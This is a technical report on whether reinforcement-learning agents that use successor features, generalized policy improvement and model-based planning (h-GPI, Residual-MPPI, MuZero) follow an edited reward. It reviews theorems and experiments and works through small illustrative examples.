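$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\text{GPI}}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w' - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

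The proof compares GPI with a single stored policy j. The guarantee above ensures that GPI does no worse than this policy, apart from the ε term. Following policy j on the new task amounts to ignoring the edit, so the last section's limit of 2δ/(1−γ) applies. Here δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the two weight vectors.

The proof never uses GPI's ability to switch between policies. An agent that only followed the stored policy with the nearest weights would have the same bound, without the ε term. Any benefit from combining policies is in addition to what the bound guarantees, and the size of that benefit can't be predicted from the bound.

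In one of their tests, an agent moves through four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes. The rewards for the classes change every 20,000 steps to new random values between −1 and 1. With φ_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, a stored task at a distance of 0.1 guarantees only that the loss is at most 4, which equals the reward for picking up four objects of the highest possible value at once. Keeping a stored task within 0.1 of every possible task would require about 5,800 policies on an even grid, or 160,000 with a fourth class.

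The agent faced only 250 tasks, but its average return was more than double that of a rival method that also reuses old policies. The agents kept learning during each task, so this result does not isolate the effect of editing the reward.

An agent controlling a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions and was tested on eight others, with the new reward weights supplied. Its features were the negative distances to all twelve targets, so the successor features already covered everything the new tasks would reward. As the agent trained on the four targets, its performance on the other eight improved too. Each task's weights were 1 for its own target and 0 for the rest, so the weights of any two tasks were √2 apart, however far apart their targets were. The bound is therefore the same for all eight new targets and cannot distinguish the easy ones from the hard ones.

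### Apples and pears

The following calculation is original to this report and uses no discounting. An agent collects apples and pears. From the start, it can exit, take route B, or walk to a junction that leads to routes A and C.

| Route | Apples | Pears | Worth under weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| A, from the junction | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| C, from the junction | 7 | 0 | 7 |

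The library holds the best policy for apples alone, which takes A, and the best policy for pears alone, which takes B. At the junction, the pear policy would also take A, because A has 12 pears.

An engineer edits the weights to (1, −1), so each pear subtracts as much reward as an apple adds. Both stored policies would take A from the junction, so GPI values walking to the junction at −2. It values B at −15 and the exit at 0, so the agent exits. The unedited apple policy would have earned −2 and the best route earns 7, so the fraction followed is (0 + 2)/(7 + 2) = 2/9.

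The agent would choose correctly at the junction, where it can compare A with C directly. It never reaches the junction, because at the start it values the junction only by what its old policies would do there. With one step of lookahead, the agent simulates the walk to the junction, applies GPI there, finds C and earns 7. The next section covers tests of this combination of lookahead and GPI, called multi-step GPI.

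Changing only the new weight for pears shows how little the distance predicts:

| Weight for pears | Distance to nearest trained weights | Unedited apple policy | GPI | Best route | Fraction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | undefined |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 7 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 7 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 2 | −14 | 0 | 7 | 0.67 |

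Weights of +1 and −1 for pears are equally far from the trained weights, but GPI loses nothing at +1 and 7 at −1. Without discounting, the factor 1/(1−γ) is infinite. But each route gives its fruit in a single step, so the same proof limits the loss to 2 × 15.6 × 1, or about 31, for both weights. The actual loss jumps from 0 to 7 at a weight of −0.83, where A becomes worth less than exiting. Beyond that point, the fraction followed rises with distance although the agent's behavior stays the same, because the unedited policy it is compared with keeps getting worse.

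Larger experiments suggest that such failures may be uncommon in some environments. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, trained an agent in a three-dimensional room full of objects, using only camera images and tasks with positive rewards. On new tasks, the agent estimated the weights from the rewards it received, without changing its library. It behaved well almost at once, even when some objects had negative rewards. Avoiding an object in an open room usually takes only a small detour, which may explain why the agent did not get stuck as the fruit collector does.

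### Rewards the features cannot express

So far, the new reward has only needed new weights. It may also depend on something that no weighting of the features can reproduce, such as the ripeness of the fruit when the features only count pieces. In that case, the agent can at best use the weights that fit the new reward most closely. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the least-squares formula for finding them from a small set of states with known rewards:

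$$w' = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\phi^{\top}\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\, r\right]$$

The remainder, r − φ · w′, is the *residual*. The agent does not include it when computing values from its successor features, so two rewards with the same fitted weights produce the same behavior, however much the rewards differ. The formula averages over the available data, so the weights also depend on where those data came from.

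In a simple case, the edit can have no effect. Suppose the only feature φ is a car's position in its lane, which is −1, 0 or 1, each equally common in the data. The new reward r is 1 in the middle and 0 at either edge. The average of φr is then zero, so the fitted weight is zero and the agent has no preference between positions. Adding a constant feature would not help, because the fit would then predict a reward of 1/3 everywhere.

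In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended their bound to such rewards. Let r̂ be a reward that the features can express, ideally the one closest to the new reward r, and let r_j be the rewards of the stored tasks. Writing the largest difference over all states and actions as ‖·‖, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r - \hat r\rVert + \min_j \lVert \hat r - r_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

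Storing more policies can reduce ‖r̂ − r_j‖, the distance to the nearest trained reward, but only better features can reduce ‖r − r̂‖. A planner can lessen the effect of the residual r − r̂ if its reward predictor scores simulated steps with the full new reward. The residual is then missing only beyond the search depth H, which causes an error of at most γ^H ‖r − r̂‖/(1−γ) in a stored policy's value.

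To test the effect of a residual, Barreto and colleagues retrained their agent on tasks that always gave two of the four object types the same reward, so the features it learned could not represent a difference between those types. On new tasks that rewarded the two types differently, this limitation hurt performance in some cases but generally had little effect. The result fits a bound that rises smoothly with the residual, although an agent can behave well even when the bound is high.

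Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, remove the need for a weighted sum. For each policy, their agent learns how often every possible feature vector will occur, discounted by how far ahead it lies:

$$\xi^{\pi}(s,a,\phi) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, p(\phi_k = \phi \mid s, a, \pi)$$

The agent finds the policy's value under any reward function R(φ) by multiplying ξ by R for each feature vector and adding up the results. In the lane example, a policy that stays in the middle and one that picks an edge by coin toss at every step both have successor features of zero. Their ξ functions differ, so this calculation shows that only one of them earns the new reward.

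This takes more learning, because ten features with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations, while successor features need only ten totals per action. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda report that their method outperformed successor features in tests with general rewards and even with weighted sums. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses successor features with GPI, again for tasks that differ only in their reward over shared features.

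Their guarantee for GPI no longer contains a residual term, provided the reward depends only on φ. It still contains the distance to the nearest trained reward, so the agent still needs a policy trained on a reward close to the new one. If φ leaves out ripeness altogether, no function of φ can reward it either.

### Building a library before the edit

An agent can behave badly even when its features can express every reward. Barreto and colleagues imagine base tasks in which every object has a negative reward. Standing still is then optimal in every base task, so the library contains no policy useful for collecting objects. In their 2016 paper, they suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in the library. This saves memory but does not determine which tasks the agent should train on.

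Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, choose those tasks systematically. They aim for a *convex coverage set*, a library that contains an optimal policy for every allowed choice of weights, so that GPI is optimal for all of them. Their algorithm, SFOLS, starts with one policy for each feature alone, then looks for *corner weights*, where the best policy in the library changes from one to another. By a theorem of Cheng (1988), the library's largest shortfall always lies at one of these corners. SFOLS estimates how much a new policy could gain at each corner, trains one at the corner with the largest estimated gain, and repeats until no corner offers a gain.

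For the apples and pears, the algorithm would stop after the two policies already stored. Their only corner is at weights (3/13, 10/13), where A and B are both worth 11.5 and no policy is worth more. The library is complete for the weights Alegre and colleagues allow, which are non-negative and add up to 1, but it fails at (1, −1). Route C gives fewer apples and fewer pears than A, so it is never the best choice under the allowed weights and the algorithm never stores it. The restriction excludes some tasks, although Alegre and colleagues argue that it loses no generality because rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. Rescaling changes a weight's sign only when the factor is negative, and that reverses the task.

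Before training, an engineer who expects penalties can define the feature as minus the number of pears. The algorithm then starts with A and a policy that collects no pears. If that policy exits without collecting anything, the new corner is at weights (6/11, 5/11), where both policies are worth 0 and C is worth 3.8. The algorithm therefore learns C, and the later edit fully succeeds. Alegre and colleagues do something similar in a test with a treasure-hunting submarine, where one feature is a time penalty of −1 at every step.

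In that test, GPI recovered the full coverage set from three stored policies. On a simulated robot arm, SFOLS reached a level after five rounds of training that other ways of choosing tasks had not reached after fifteen. When the weights then changed at random every 10,000 steps, its library always performed at least as well as the others. These changes stayed within the allowed weights, so the test does not cover a reward whose sign flips.

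*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) presents a method that needs fewer base policies than GPI methods to be optimal on new tasks, and its advantage grows with the number of features. The option keyboard is a learned rule that chooses the weights given to GPI in each state, which can differ from the task's own weights. With the two original fruit policies, weights of (1, 0) at the start would send the agent to the junction, and (1, −1) would then select C. However, the rule would have to be trained before the edit to make this switch. The paper also proves that the method can solve some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of features. Forward-backward representations, covered in the section on benchmarks, go further by training a single network for a continuous range of tasks.

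When the task is to reach a goal, a small library of policies can cover a very large number of edits. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) divide each of k features into m ranges and train a separate policy to bring each feature into each range. If the agent can control every feature without disturbing the others, GPI can reach at least (m+1)^k goals with km policies, where the extra 1 counts the option of ignoring a feature. With six features and nine ranges, 54 policies cover a million goals. The result guarantees that the agent eventually reaches the goal, but not by the shortest route, and it excludes tasks such as cooking, where the order of the steps matters.

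Grimm and colleagues tested GPI using the positions of an agent and two objects it could drag as features. GPI solved every type of task at least half the time almost immediately, while an agent that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000 steps for similar results. Dragging an object also moves the agent, so the features were not fully independent and the theorem does not cover these good results. When they used rotated mixtures of the same positions instead, GPI improved much less.

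## Tests that change the reward and vary the depth of planning

The fruit collector in the last section needed only one step of lookahead to find the best route. Two studies measure how much lookahead helps on new tasks by running agents at several search depths. In both, the value estimates at the end of the search also change with the new task, so the studies show what depth adds when the estimates are not left over from an old task. The closest evidence on what happens when the old estimates are kept comes from planners that add a new reward to an old one.

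### Planning for h steps, then consulting the library

*Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) combines a world model with a library of successor features in a method called h-GPI, where h is the search depth. The model predicts the reward features φ instead of a reward, so one trained model works for any weights, and changing the reward only requires new weights w′.

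To choose an action, the agent first uses the model to list the states it could reach in up to h steps. It scores each state at depth h by the best action under any stored policy, with values computed for w′. Then it works backward to the present. At each step it adds the predicted reward φ · w′ to the discounted score of what follows and keeps the best action. The result is the action that starts the plan with the highest expected value of

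$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, \phi_k \cdot w' \;+\; \gamma^h \max_{a'} \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s_h,a') \cdot w'$$

The method is ordinary GPI at h = 0 and approaches pure planning as h grows. The expression has the same form as an edited planner's score, except that a value computed for the new reward replaces the old value.

In the corridor with the swapped goals, the new goal is eight steps to the right. Suppose the library holds only a policy of walking left. At a depth of seven, the search reaches the square beside the new goal, where the successor features correctly value the next step. The agent therefore turns right even if the goal is worth only 0.5, whereas the planner with old values needed a depth of 14. Below a depth of seven, every plan scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

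### What the two theorems say about depth

The first theorem gives a minimum for what the agent earns when its library and its model are both imperfect. Let ε be the largest error in the library's value estimates and ε_r the largest error in a predicted reward. The model's error ε_p is the largest sum of differences between true and predicted next-state probabilities. Then

$$q^{h}(s,a) \;\ge\; (T^{*})^h \max_i q^{\pi_i}(s,a) \;-\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\gamma^h \epsilon + c_h\right)$$

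$$c_h = \frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_r + \gamma\,\epsilon_p\, v_{\max}\right)$$

The operator T* applies the Bellman equation once, with the best action in the next state. Applying it h times gives what the agent could earn by planning perfectly for h steps and then following the best stored policy. Planning reduces the library's error to γ^h ε. The model adds a little error at every simulated step, and the model's errors sum to c_h.

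At h = 0 the theorem reduces to the GPI guarantee that Barreto and colleagues proved. Alegre and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call their guarantee strictly better than GPI's under a perfect model, because planning cannot improve on a library that already contains an optimal policy with exact values. They also define v_max as the magnitude of the highest optimal value, but the proof requires the largest magnitude of any value involved. The difference matters when rewards are negative, as they can be in two of their three test domains.

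The second theorem adds planning to the last section's bound on the loss against the best possible policy for w′:

$$q^{*}(s,a) - q^{h}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert + \gamma^h\epsilon + c_h\right)$$

Planning reduces the effect of ε in this bound, but the distance to the nearest trained weights has no factor of γ^h, so that term does not shrink as the agent plans deeper. With a perfect model and unlimited depth, though, the agent behaves optimally under any weights, whatever its library contains, so the theorem is true but its bound is looser than it needs to be.

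One step in the proof explains this. Alegre and colleagues start from the first theorem and then replace (T*)^h max q by max q alone. The step is valid because planning can only raise the value of a stored policy, but it discards the benefit of planning. T* is also a *contraction*, meaning that each application multiplies the largest gap to the optimal values by at most γ. Before any planning, the gap between the optimal values and the best stored policy is at most 2/(1−γ) times φ_max times the distance. Keeping the operator therefore gives

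$$q^{*} - (T^{*})^h \max_i q^{\pi_i} \;\le\; \gamma^h\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert$$

and the whole bound becomes

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\gamma^h\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right) + (1-\gamma^h)\,M\right], \qquad M = \frac{\epsilon_r+\gamma\,\epsilon_p\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This version was derived for this report and needs only the original theorem's assumptions. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of M, which measures the model's errors, and a quantity that combines the distance to the new reward with the library's errors. Deeper search shifts the weight toward M, so it improves the guarantee whenever M is the smaller of the two.

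The published theorem's bound falls with depth only if ε is larger than M. If the successor features are exact and the model is slightly inaccurate, that bound is lowest with no planning, however far the new reward is from the old ones. In contrast, planning lowers the tighter bound whenever the distance term exceeds M.

Neither version is tight enough to give a useful estimate of the loss in practice. In the grid experiment below, γ is 0.95, and a task that weights all three object types equally is 0.82 away from the nearest trained task. Twelve objects with these weights are worth only 4 in total, but the published bound allows a loss of at least 33 from distance alone, and the tighter bound allows about 20 at a depth of ten.

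### Three domains, twenty agents each

Alegre and colleagues tested h-GPI in a grid and on two simulated robot arms. In every domain, the training tasks rewarded one feature at a time, and the agent received the weights of each new task directly.

| Domain | Reward features | New weights | Search depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | Objects collected, of three types | 32 evenly spaced sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 | 0 to 10 |
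| Reacher | Closeness of the arm's tip to each of four targets | Every combination of +1 and −1 | 0 to 5 |
| FetchPush | Closeness of a block to each of four targets | Every combination of +1 and −1 | 0 to 5 |

FourRoom is a 13-by-13 grid of four rooms, in which 10% of the agent's moves go in a random direction. The grid is small enough to store successor features in a table. Each policy trained for a million steps. For the arms, a single neural network learned successor features for all four training tasks over 200,000 steps, and the world model consisted of seven networks. FetchPush is the hardest domain, because the arm has to push the block with its gripper and the state has 19 dimensions.

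In each domain, Alegre and colleagues trained agents from 20 random seeds and applied every method to the same agents, so differences between depths come from planning rather than luck in training. But every method uses the new weights, so the study includes no agent that ignores the edit, and we cannot calculate a fraction followed from its results.

In FourRoom, returns rose consistently with planning depth, and one step of planning was better than GPI. With two steps, h-GPI matched a planner that searched twenty steps with the same model but had no value estimate at the end of its search. This is probably because the successor features account for objects anywhere in the grid, including those beyond the search depth.

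The new tasks in FourRoom, though, are only mildly different from the trained ones. Their weights all lie between the trained weights, so an object that was worth collecting never becomes one to avoid. The changes are larger for the robot arms. Fifteen of the 16 combinations of +1 and −1 include at least one negative weight, which means that the arm or the block should stay away from a target that used to attract it.

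Distance between weights hardly distinguishes these tasks. A task that rewards closeness to all four targets is √3 from the nearest trained weights, and so is a task that rewards closeness to one target and penalizes closeness to the other three. Only the task with four negative weights is farther, at √7. The theorems therefore give the same distance term for 15 of the 16 tasks, even though some of them penalize closeness to most of the targets the agent learned to approach.

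On both arms, h-GPI did better than GPI, a planner without a value estimate, and constrained GPI, which limits errors in the value estimates for new tasks. In FetchPush, h-GPI planned at most five steps ahead and still did better than the planner without a value estimate, which planned up to 15. These results are the study's best evidence that a short search helps when some rewards change sign, provided that the value estimates used beyond the search change too.

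In FetchPush, returns dipped slightly at intermediate planning depths, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned model. The mean return at every depth still stayed above that of GPI. Neither version of the bound predicts such a dip, because each moves in a single direction as h grows. However, a bound limits only the worst case, and actual performance can vary within that limit.

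### Adding noise to the values

In the FourRoom study, Alegre and colleagues also made the agent's values wrong on purpose by adding random noise to the successor features of every stored policy in every state. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. At h = 0, the agent failed badly at all three noise levels, but with enough planning it came close to its performance without noise.

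Even a little noise in the value estimates can ruin GPI. Stepping away from a nearby object instead of toward it delays the reward by about two steps, which at γ = 0.95 lowers the object's discounted value by about 10%. Noise of 0.1 can easily reverse that choice. A planner that simulates picking up the object counts its full reward, which this noise cannot change.

This noise is the closest the study comes to testing old values, but the two kinds of error differ in size and pattern. If the weight of an object type falls from 1 to 0, an old value head is wrong by about 1 in the square next to a single such object, which is five times the strongest noise. Random noise also misleads the agent in different ways in different states, whereas old values around a former goal draw it toward the same place from every side, which is why the corridor agent waited beside the wrong exit. So an agent that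 recovers from noise at a moderate planning depth may not recover from old values at that depth.

### When the agent has to infer the new task

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must find out what has changed without any update to their weights. The agents train on recorded data from 20 related tasks in each simulated-robot environment. A context encoder network turns observed steps, including their rewards, into a vector z that describes the task. The world model, reward predictor, policy and value head all take z as input. On a new task, z starts at zero and the agent updates it at every step.

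For most of the paper, the world model only helps the agent learn a good representation, and the policy acts without planning. One experiment adds a planner that samples action sequences much as TD-MPC2 does. Nakhaei and colleagues varied the planner's search depth, with and without a Q-function that estimates the return beyond the last simulated step. They trained this Q-function to give conservative estimates for actions missing from the recorded data, because the planner would otherwise tend to choose actions whose values the Q-function overestimates.

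Averaged over six random seeds, performance on new tasks improved with planning depth. Adding the Q-function also generally helped, most at short depths. This agrees with the FourRoom result and with the theory that when the search is short, most of the score comes from the value head, even if the value head is out of date.

The Q-function here was not out of date, because it takes z as an input and its estimates change as soon as the agent infers a new task. Of the nine robot environments, four change only the reward, through a different target speed or running direction. Two change only the physics, through a robot's mass or its friction with the ground. The other three can change both the target speed and the length of a body part. The conclusions about planning do not separate these cases, so they give no estimate of how much depth helps when only the reward changes.

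An agent of this kind can follow a new reward only if z captures it. Without planning, an agent whose encoder was trained only to predict future latent states and rewards scored 395 when the target speed of a simulated cheetah changed. When Nakhaei and colleagues also trained the encoder to tell tasks apart, the score rose to 764. For an ant that had to run in a new direction, the same addition raised the score from 488 to 863. A deeper search would not have corrected the first encoder's mistakes, because the reward predictor inside the search uses the same z, so the planner would have added up the wrong rewards over more steps.

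The paper also compares new tasks drawn from the trained ranges with tasks outside them. The following scores are for the four environments where only the reward changes, again without planning:

| Environment | Inside the trained ranges | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | 706 | 756 |
| Finger, target speed | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, target speed | 786 | 773 |
| Ant, running direction | 756 | 411 |

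The new speeds fill gaps between trained ranges, and the agents handled them about as well as familiar ones. Nakhaei and colleagues attribute the ant's lower score to extrapolation beyond the trained directions. But the angles they list as outside the trained range, between π and 1.5π in either direction, point the same way as angles inside it. If the listed ranges are correct, the ant's new tasks were all in the backward half of the directions it trained on, and something else must explain the drop, such as the small number of training tasks that pointed backward. The scores are not relative to the best possible score for each task, so small differences between the columns may mean little.

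### A new reward with the old value in place

Neither study tests a planner that keeps its old value function when the reward changes, because h-GPI recomputes its values for the new weights and the Q-function in the other study receives z as an input. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a planner that does keep it. The goal is to adapt a trained policy, such as one for running forward, to an additional reward r_add without training it further. The new task is to maximize ωr + r_add, where r is the original reward and ω sets its weight.

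The baseline Valued-MPPI samples plans around the trained policy and scores every simulated step with the new reward. Beyond the last step, it uses the original policy's value function. A second baseline, Guided-MPPI, is the same but without the value function, so comparing the two shows how much the original value function contributes to planning for a new reward. The tests covered four simulated robots. For two of them, the new reward penalized the angle of one joint, as if its motor were broken. Another robot received a bonus for height, and the last received a bonus for moving along a second axis.

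Wang and colleagues designed these baselines to show that their own method, Residual-MPPI, is preferable even to planners that know the original reward or value. Residual-MPPI needs neither of them. It scores each step by

$$r_{\text{add}}(s,a) + \omega' \log \pi(a|s)$$

where π is the original policy and ω′ sets how strongly the planner should keep to it. The logarithm of the policy stands in for the original reward, because a good policy gives high probability to the actions which that reward favors.

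This score contains the old value function in a hidden form. Wang and colleagues assume that π is optimal for the original reward plus a bonus for varied actions, with weight α. For such a policy, α log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). In a deterministic environment, that is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Adding this up over a plan of H steps cancels every value in between:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \alpha \log \pi(a_k|s_k) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^H V_{\text{old}}(s_H) - V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

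The last term is the same for every plan, so it does not affect the choice. If ω′ = ωα, Residual-MPPI ranks plans exactly as a planner would if it used the new reward inside the search and the old value, multiplied by ω, beyond it. This derivation is also original to this report. The equality is only approximate in the experiments, because the original policies were trained networks and not exactly optimal.

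The results for Residual-MPPI are thus encouraging evidence about planning with old values. On the four robots, the method improved substantially on the additional task while largely keeping its performance on the original one. On three of the four, its total reward was comparable to that of an agent trained on the new task for four million steps. A planner that sampled from the original policy but scored plans only by r_add balanced the two tasks less well. In the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*, Residual-MPPI made GT Sophy, a champion-level agent, follow additional constraints on its driving.

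These edits are milder than the swapped goals in the corridor because the original reward remains part of the new one, so the old values are wrong only about future r_add. On the four robots, r_add also depends on something the robot can change almost immediately, such as a joint angle or its height, so even a short search captures most of its effect. An edit that removes the old reward, or places a new one far away, would lack these advantages. The main comparison varies how the planner scores plans but not how far ahead it looks, so it does not show at what depth such an edit would succeed.

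Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, treat the old value differently depending on the edit. Their planner, MBOP, learns a world model, a policy and a value head from logs of a running system. To give it a new goal, they set the weight of the old return to zero, which removes both the old reward and the old value. To add a constraint, such as a region to avoid, they keep both and subtract a penalty, so the constrained version is another planner that combines a new reward term with an old value. They present both kinds of edit as evidence that one trained system can adapt to new goals and constraints without further learning.

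MBOP's value head estimates the return over a fixed number of future steps instead of all of them, which limits the error an edit can cause. If an edit changes the reward of each step by at most δ, a value head that covers n steps is wrong by at most nδ. With n = 20 that is 20δ, compared with 100δ for an ordinary value head at γ = 0.99. However, the planner ignores everything beyond those steps, even when the reward has not changed.

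A policy that imitates the logged behavior suggests MBOP's plans. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) criticizes MBOP for depending so strongly on this policy that its planning becomes too restrictive. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold note that versions without the policy can pursue goals and satisfy constraints when there is more data. If such a version followed a reward edit, that would not show that the full planner follows the same edit, because removing the policy also changes which plans are scored.

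## Tests that keep the reward and vary the search, the model and the prior

An engineer who edits a reward could also remove the old policy from the planner, so that it no longer steers the search toward old behavior. Whether the planner would still work depends on how well its world model and value head handle unfamiliar plans. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on MuZero between 2019 and 2023. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the first ones when they introduced the agent. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) varied how and when the agent searches. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate the agent's model is and replaced the agent's prior. All of these studies tested agents on the reward used in training, so applying their results to an edited reward is an inference.

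### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's network has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function computes a policy prior and a value from each hidden state. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues run the dynamics function for five steps, using actions the agent actually took. They penalize errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies, but never compare a hidden state with an observation.

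In board games, MuZero leaves out the reward term because its value head already learns to predict the final result. Its version of Go therefore has no trained reward predictor to edit. The search doesn't treat the end of a game specially, so even a finished position gets its score from the value head. To reward a different result, an engineer would have to train a new component and change the search to use it.

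The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls MuZero's model *value-equivalent*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the definition, which depends on a chosen set of policies Π and a chosen set of value functions 𝒱. If the rewards are the same, a learned model P̂ is equivalent to the true model P when, in every state s,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\,\pi}\left[V(s')\mid s\right] = \mathbb{E}_{P,\,\pi}\left[V(s')\mid s\right] \qquad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi,\; V\in\mathcal{V}$$

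The model may predict the wrong next state as long as the expected value is correct for every policy in a set Π and every value function in a set 𝒱. Fewer models meet this condition as the sets grow, and only the true model meets it if they contain every policy and every value function. Editing the reward introduces a value function that may lie outside 𝒱, and the best policy for the new reward may lie outside Π.

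For example, suppose one button leads to a red room and another to a blue room, and both rooms were worth 5 under the old reward. A model that predicts the same hidden state after either button can still get every old value right. If an engineer then adds a reward for being in the red room, the planner has no basis for choosing between the buttons, however accurate the new reward predictor is. The model is less likely to give both rooms the same hidden state if they require different actions, because the policy term would penalize that.

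Rawat describes a 2025 analysis by Voelcker and colleagues, which found that minimizing MuZero's loss does not in general minimize the error in the value function. Voelcker and colleagues propose a corrected loss. Rawat also notes that training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts. This second problem remains open.

One possible remedy is to train the model to predict observations as well. Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for this on five tasks. Agents started improving sooner on most of them and the model became somewhat more accurate, but final scores hardly changed. Those scores are weak evidence against the remedy, because information that the old reward never needed can't raise the score on it. The same information might still be useful after the reward is edited.

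### More search with the same network

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second. The trained network played much better with more search, and it kept improving up to ten seconds per move, the most they tested. Its learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one. Across 57 Atari games, a network trained with 50 simulations improved only slightly with more search and leveled off at about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

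They also ran one network in Ms. Pac-Man and one in Go with different numbers of simulations at successive stages of training. In both games, search improved on the raw policy network throughout, but by much more in Go. A tree search can therefore usefully depart from its prior, but in Go it does so by evaluating more positions with the value head. If the value head still reflected the old reward, more search would probably make the agent better at the old task.

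### Where planning helps

Hamrick and colleagues separated three uses of search: computing the network's training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at test time. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three control tasks with simulated bodies. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full agent.

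| Search for learning targets | Search when acting in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7 |
| Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| One step | Full | No | 66.7 |
| Full | Full | No | 90.3 |
| Full | Full | Full | 100 |

The policy network alone keeps a median of about nine tenths of the full agent's score. Search at test time matters far more in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum and balance it. Without search, the agent scores 56 in Go and 33 in Acrobot.

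More search than the agent used in training rarely helped. In a test of saved agents on the seven tasks other than Go, agents scored 7.4 points higher with the usual amount of search than with none. With 625 simulations, at least twelve times the usual number, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual search. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model add up. Yet when they replaced the model with the real simulator, extra search still gained only about 2 points at the median. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but there the simulator also reveals hidden information, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

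Search may add little on an unchanged reward because, as He and colleagues point out, the policy network may already be close to optimal. Small gains there therefore don't show that search would achieve little after an edit. An edit can make the network's preferred actions wrong, which leaves search much more to improve. Whether search can make that improvement depends on how accurate the model and the value head are in unfamiliar situations.

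Hamrick and colleagues came closer to this situation by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on others, with the scoring rules unchanged. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. The real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But even with the simulator, performance leveled off far below that of agents trained on the test mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

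The simulator makes no prediction errors, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute that late decline to the value head and the policy prior. They conclude that planning can make up for small changes in the environment but does not by itself produce strong generalization. In the last section, Alegre and colleagues found that a few steps of planning helped on new rewards, but their agents recomputed the values for each new task. MuZero's value head stayed unchanged, as it would if only the reward were edited.

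### Why shallow search was enough in training

The same study found that deep search is often unnecessary. Hamrick and colleagues fixed the number of simulations and either limited the tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 or left it unlimited. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Reward still tended to rise with depth in Go (rank correlation 0.96) and, less consistently, in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man (0.5 to 0.6), but it tended to fall with depth in Minipacman (−0.88).

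In a related test, the tree had unlimited depth, but the search weighed promising actions against untried ones only in its first few steps and then sampled actions from the prior. This simpler search did about as well as the full one everywhere except perhaps in Go, where the correlation of 0.52 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These results do not show that shallow search is enough for an edited planner. In both tests, the agents searched only during training and acted from the policy network at test time, so the scores measure the quality of the policy trained with each kind of search. The value head was also trained on the same reward that the search used. Searching two steps ahead may be enough when the value head accurately estimates the return from later steps, but an edit makes those estimates inaccurate.

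### Search without the prior

Hamrick and colleagues tested how well the learned parts work with a different planner by replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search does not use the prior, and it picks the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even when the real simulator replaced the model and the value head was the only learned part still in use. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent that used five simulations to try each action once and then picked the one with the highest estimated value performed far worse than the policy network alone.

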